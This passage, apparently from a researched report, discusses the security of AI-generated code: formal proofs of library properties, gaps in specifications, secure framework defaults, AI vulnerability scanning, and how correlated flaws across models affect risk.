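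A proper test would have several models review their own code and each other's, along with repaired versions to measure false alarms. *CWE-bench* (2026) does part of this with 250 tasks in which agents must find and repair flaws in real projects without hints about what is wrong. But researchers inserted the flaws, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model overlooks the kind of flaw it tends to write.

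### What a formal proof covers

Tests and reviews examine only some of the ways a program can behave. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a particular property in every case the proof covers. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that had previously taken experts years. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are existing test programs that feed large numbers of automatically generated inputs to a library. Claude proved that each program exits normally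 on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found and patched bugs.

The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or wrong behaviour that causes no crash, such as a shop's website showing one customer another customer's order.

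In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe two other gaps that can make a valid proof misleading. The first is that the proof may describe a different program from the one people run. In one benchmark, leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. Nearly all the descriptions had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46% on matching the actual code.

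The second gap is that the proven statement may not be the intended one. In one example, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the formal version applied to no numbers and could be proved. In the same way, a proof that an application rejects all unauthorised users could be worthless if its definition of an unauthorised user matches nobody.

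Anthropic's project reduced both gaps by working directly on the compiled programs and taking the properties from existing tests. People still have to trust the description of the processor and operating system. According to Keles (2026) in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code, so people could hardly check the proofs by reading them.

Proofs about widely used libraries can protect many applications at once, but they would help less with the code that models write for each customer. Models already avoid memory-safety flaws more often than any other type of weakness. They do worst with rules that nobody wrote down, such as which data to keep secret, and somebody would have to write those rules down before a proof could cover them. Livshits doubts that people who accept generated code without reading it would do this. He describes one verification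 system that confirmed 83% of correct programs, leaving users to decide what to do with the other 17%.

### Secure defaults

A secure default protects an application even if the generated code does nothing to address the danger. Kimi-K3's feature for importing settings, for example, was open to attack because it read files with the default loader of a library for YAML, a common text format for settings. In the version that project used, the default loader created any Java objects the file specified. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted loader, and their code passed the security tests. If the restricted loader had been the default, the same code from Kimi-K3 would have blocked the attack.

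Frameworks can also provide ready-made functions for security-sensitive work. Zhao and colleagues describe a task in which Claude 4 Sonnet had to rewrite the password check of Django, a web framework. The original deliberately takes about the same time on every login attempt, even when there is no usable password to compare. Claude's version returned immediately in those cases, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames existed. An application that calls Django's own function avoids this problem even if neither the developer nor the model knows about it.

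Hosting platforms can also make settings secure by default, as Supabase did when it made new database tables unreachable from the browser. But defaults can't cover rules specific to an application, such as which customers should see which orders. The effect of secure defaults on generated code is also unmeasured, since nobody appears to have compared the same model's secure pass rate before and after a framework or platform changed a default.

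### Can AI find the flaws that AI writes?

In February 2026, Livshits argued that using AI to check AI-written code would leave the most important flaws in place. Serious vulnerabilities often appear only after an unusual sequence of conditions, and a large program has too many sequences to test them all. A reviewer that finds nothing may not have reached the flaw. An attacker can spend longer on one program or use a stronger private model, and later models may break code that current models rated safe.

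Livshits would rather restrict what a model can write in the first place, for example by requiring a bounds check wherever a program accesses a list. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so it's unclear partway through whether a missing check will come later. He therefore favours models that draft and revise the whole program at once. He reports no test of this proposal.

Most evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities on a large scale is more recent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The article doesn't say how the firms chose which ones to review, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Anthropic has since offered maintainers a free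 scanner that sends them reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026).

AI tools are also starting to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Many access errors in generated applications are logic bugs, which rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

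Fixing vulnerabilities is much slower than finding them. By 22 May 2026, projects had adopted 97 fixes for the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found. The security company Trail of Bits writes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that "finding the bugs is now the easy part". The 372 reports about radare2 went to a single volunteer, whose project's policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

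The radare2 case supports both sides. Livshits is right that a clean result doesn't prove that code is safe, since hundreds of flaws remained after the maintainer had fixed everything the first service found. But the case also shows that defenders can use a stronger model as soon as they get access to it, and every flaw they fix is one fewer for attackers to exploit. His warning about future models applies most strongly to owners of small generated applications, who may never run another scan.

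### Which defences reduce correlation

A defence can halve the average number of vulnerable programs and still leave a high risk that many are vulnerable at once. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 programs, each with a 10% chance of a flaw and a correlation of 0.1 between any two.

| Hypothetical change | Mean number vulnerable | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 95 |
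| Separate reviews, each with a 50% chance of catching the flaw | 50 | 48 |
| One shared scanner, with a 50% chance of catching the flaw everywhere and otherwise nowhere | 50 | 84 |
| Five equally popular models, four of them with a 15% flaw rate | 140 | 50 |

Separate reviews and the shared scanner prevent the same number of flaws on average. But separate reviews reduce the correlation in flaws between programs to about 0.05, while the shared scanner raises it to about 0.15, because a rule missing from the scanner leaves every program exposed to the same flaw.

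Real defences fall somewhere between these two cases. With the one-sentence reminder, about 50% of the code from three models was secure in tasks involving memory safety, file handling and loading data, but almost none was secure against information exposure or server-side request forgery. If every company used the same reminder, those two weaknesses would make up a larger share of the remaining flaws, whichever of the three models wrote the code.

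The last row assumes that flaws in different models' programs are independent. Under that assumption, using five models nearly halves the standard deviation but adds 40 vulnerable programs on average, because four of the models are weaker. The real benefit would be smaller because different models' flaws overlap. A clinic with one application should therefore choose the most secure model it can get, while variety matters more to an insurer or a government.

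Using different models as reviewers avoids much of this trade-off, because the best model can still write the code, but it adds false alarms and faulty repairs. Variety between programs can also help reviewers. Trail of Bits had OpenAI's Codex compare cryptographic libraries that follow the same standards, and the differences in their behaviour revealed several flaws. This works only if the programs contain different mistakes. If one model had written all the libraries, they might all contain the same error, which the comparison would miss.

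A company that corrects its model can remove a shared flaw from all its customers' future code, but a correction by one developer affects much less code. *PRECEPT* (2026) explains that an agent carries only its instruction files and memory from one conversation to the next, and other customers' agents don't share them. Neither correction changes applications that are already online.
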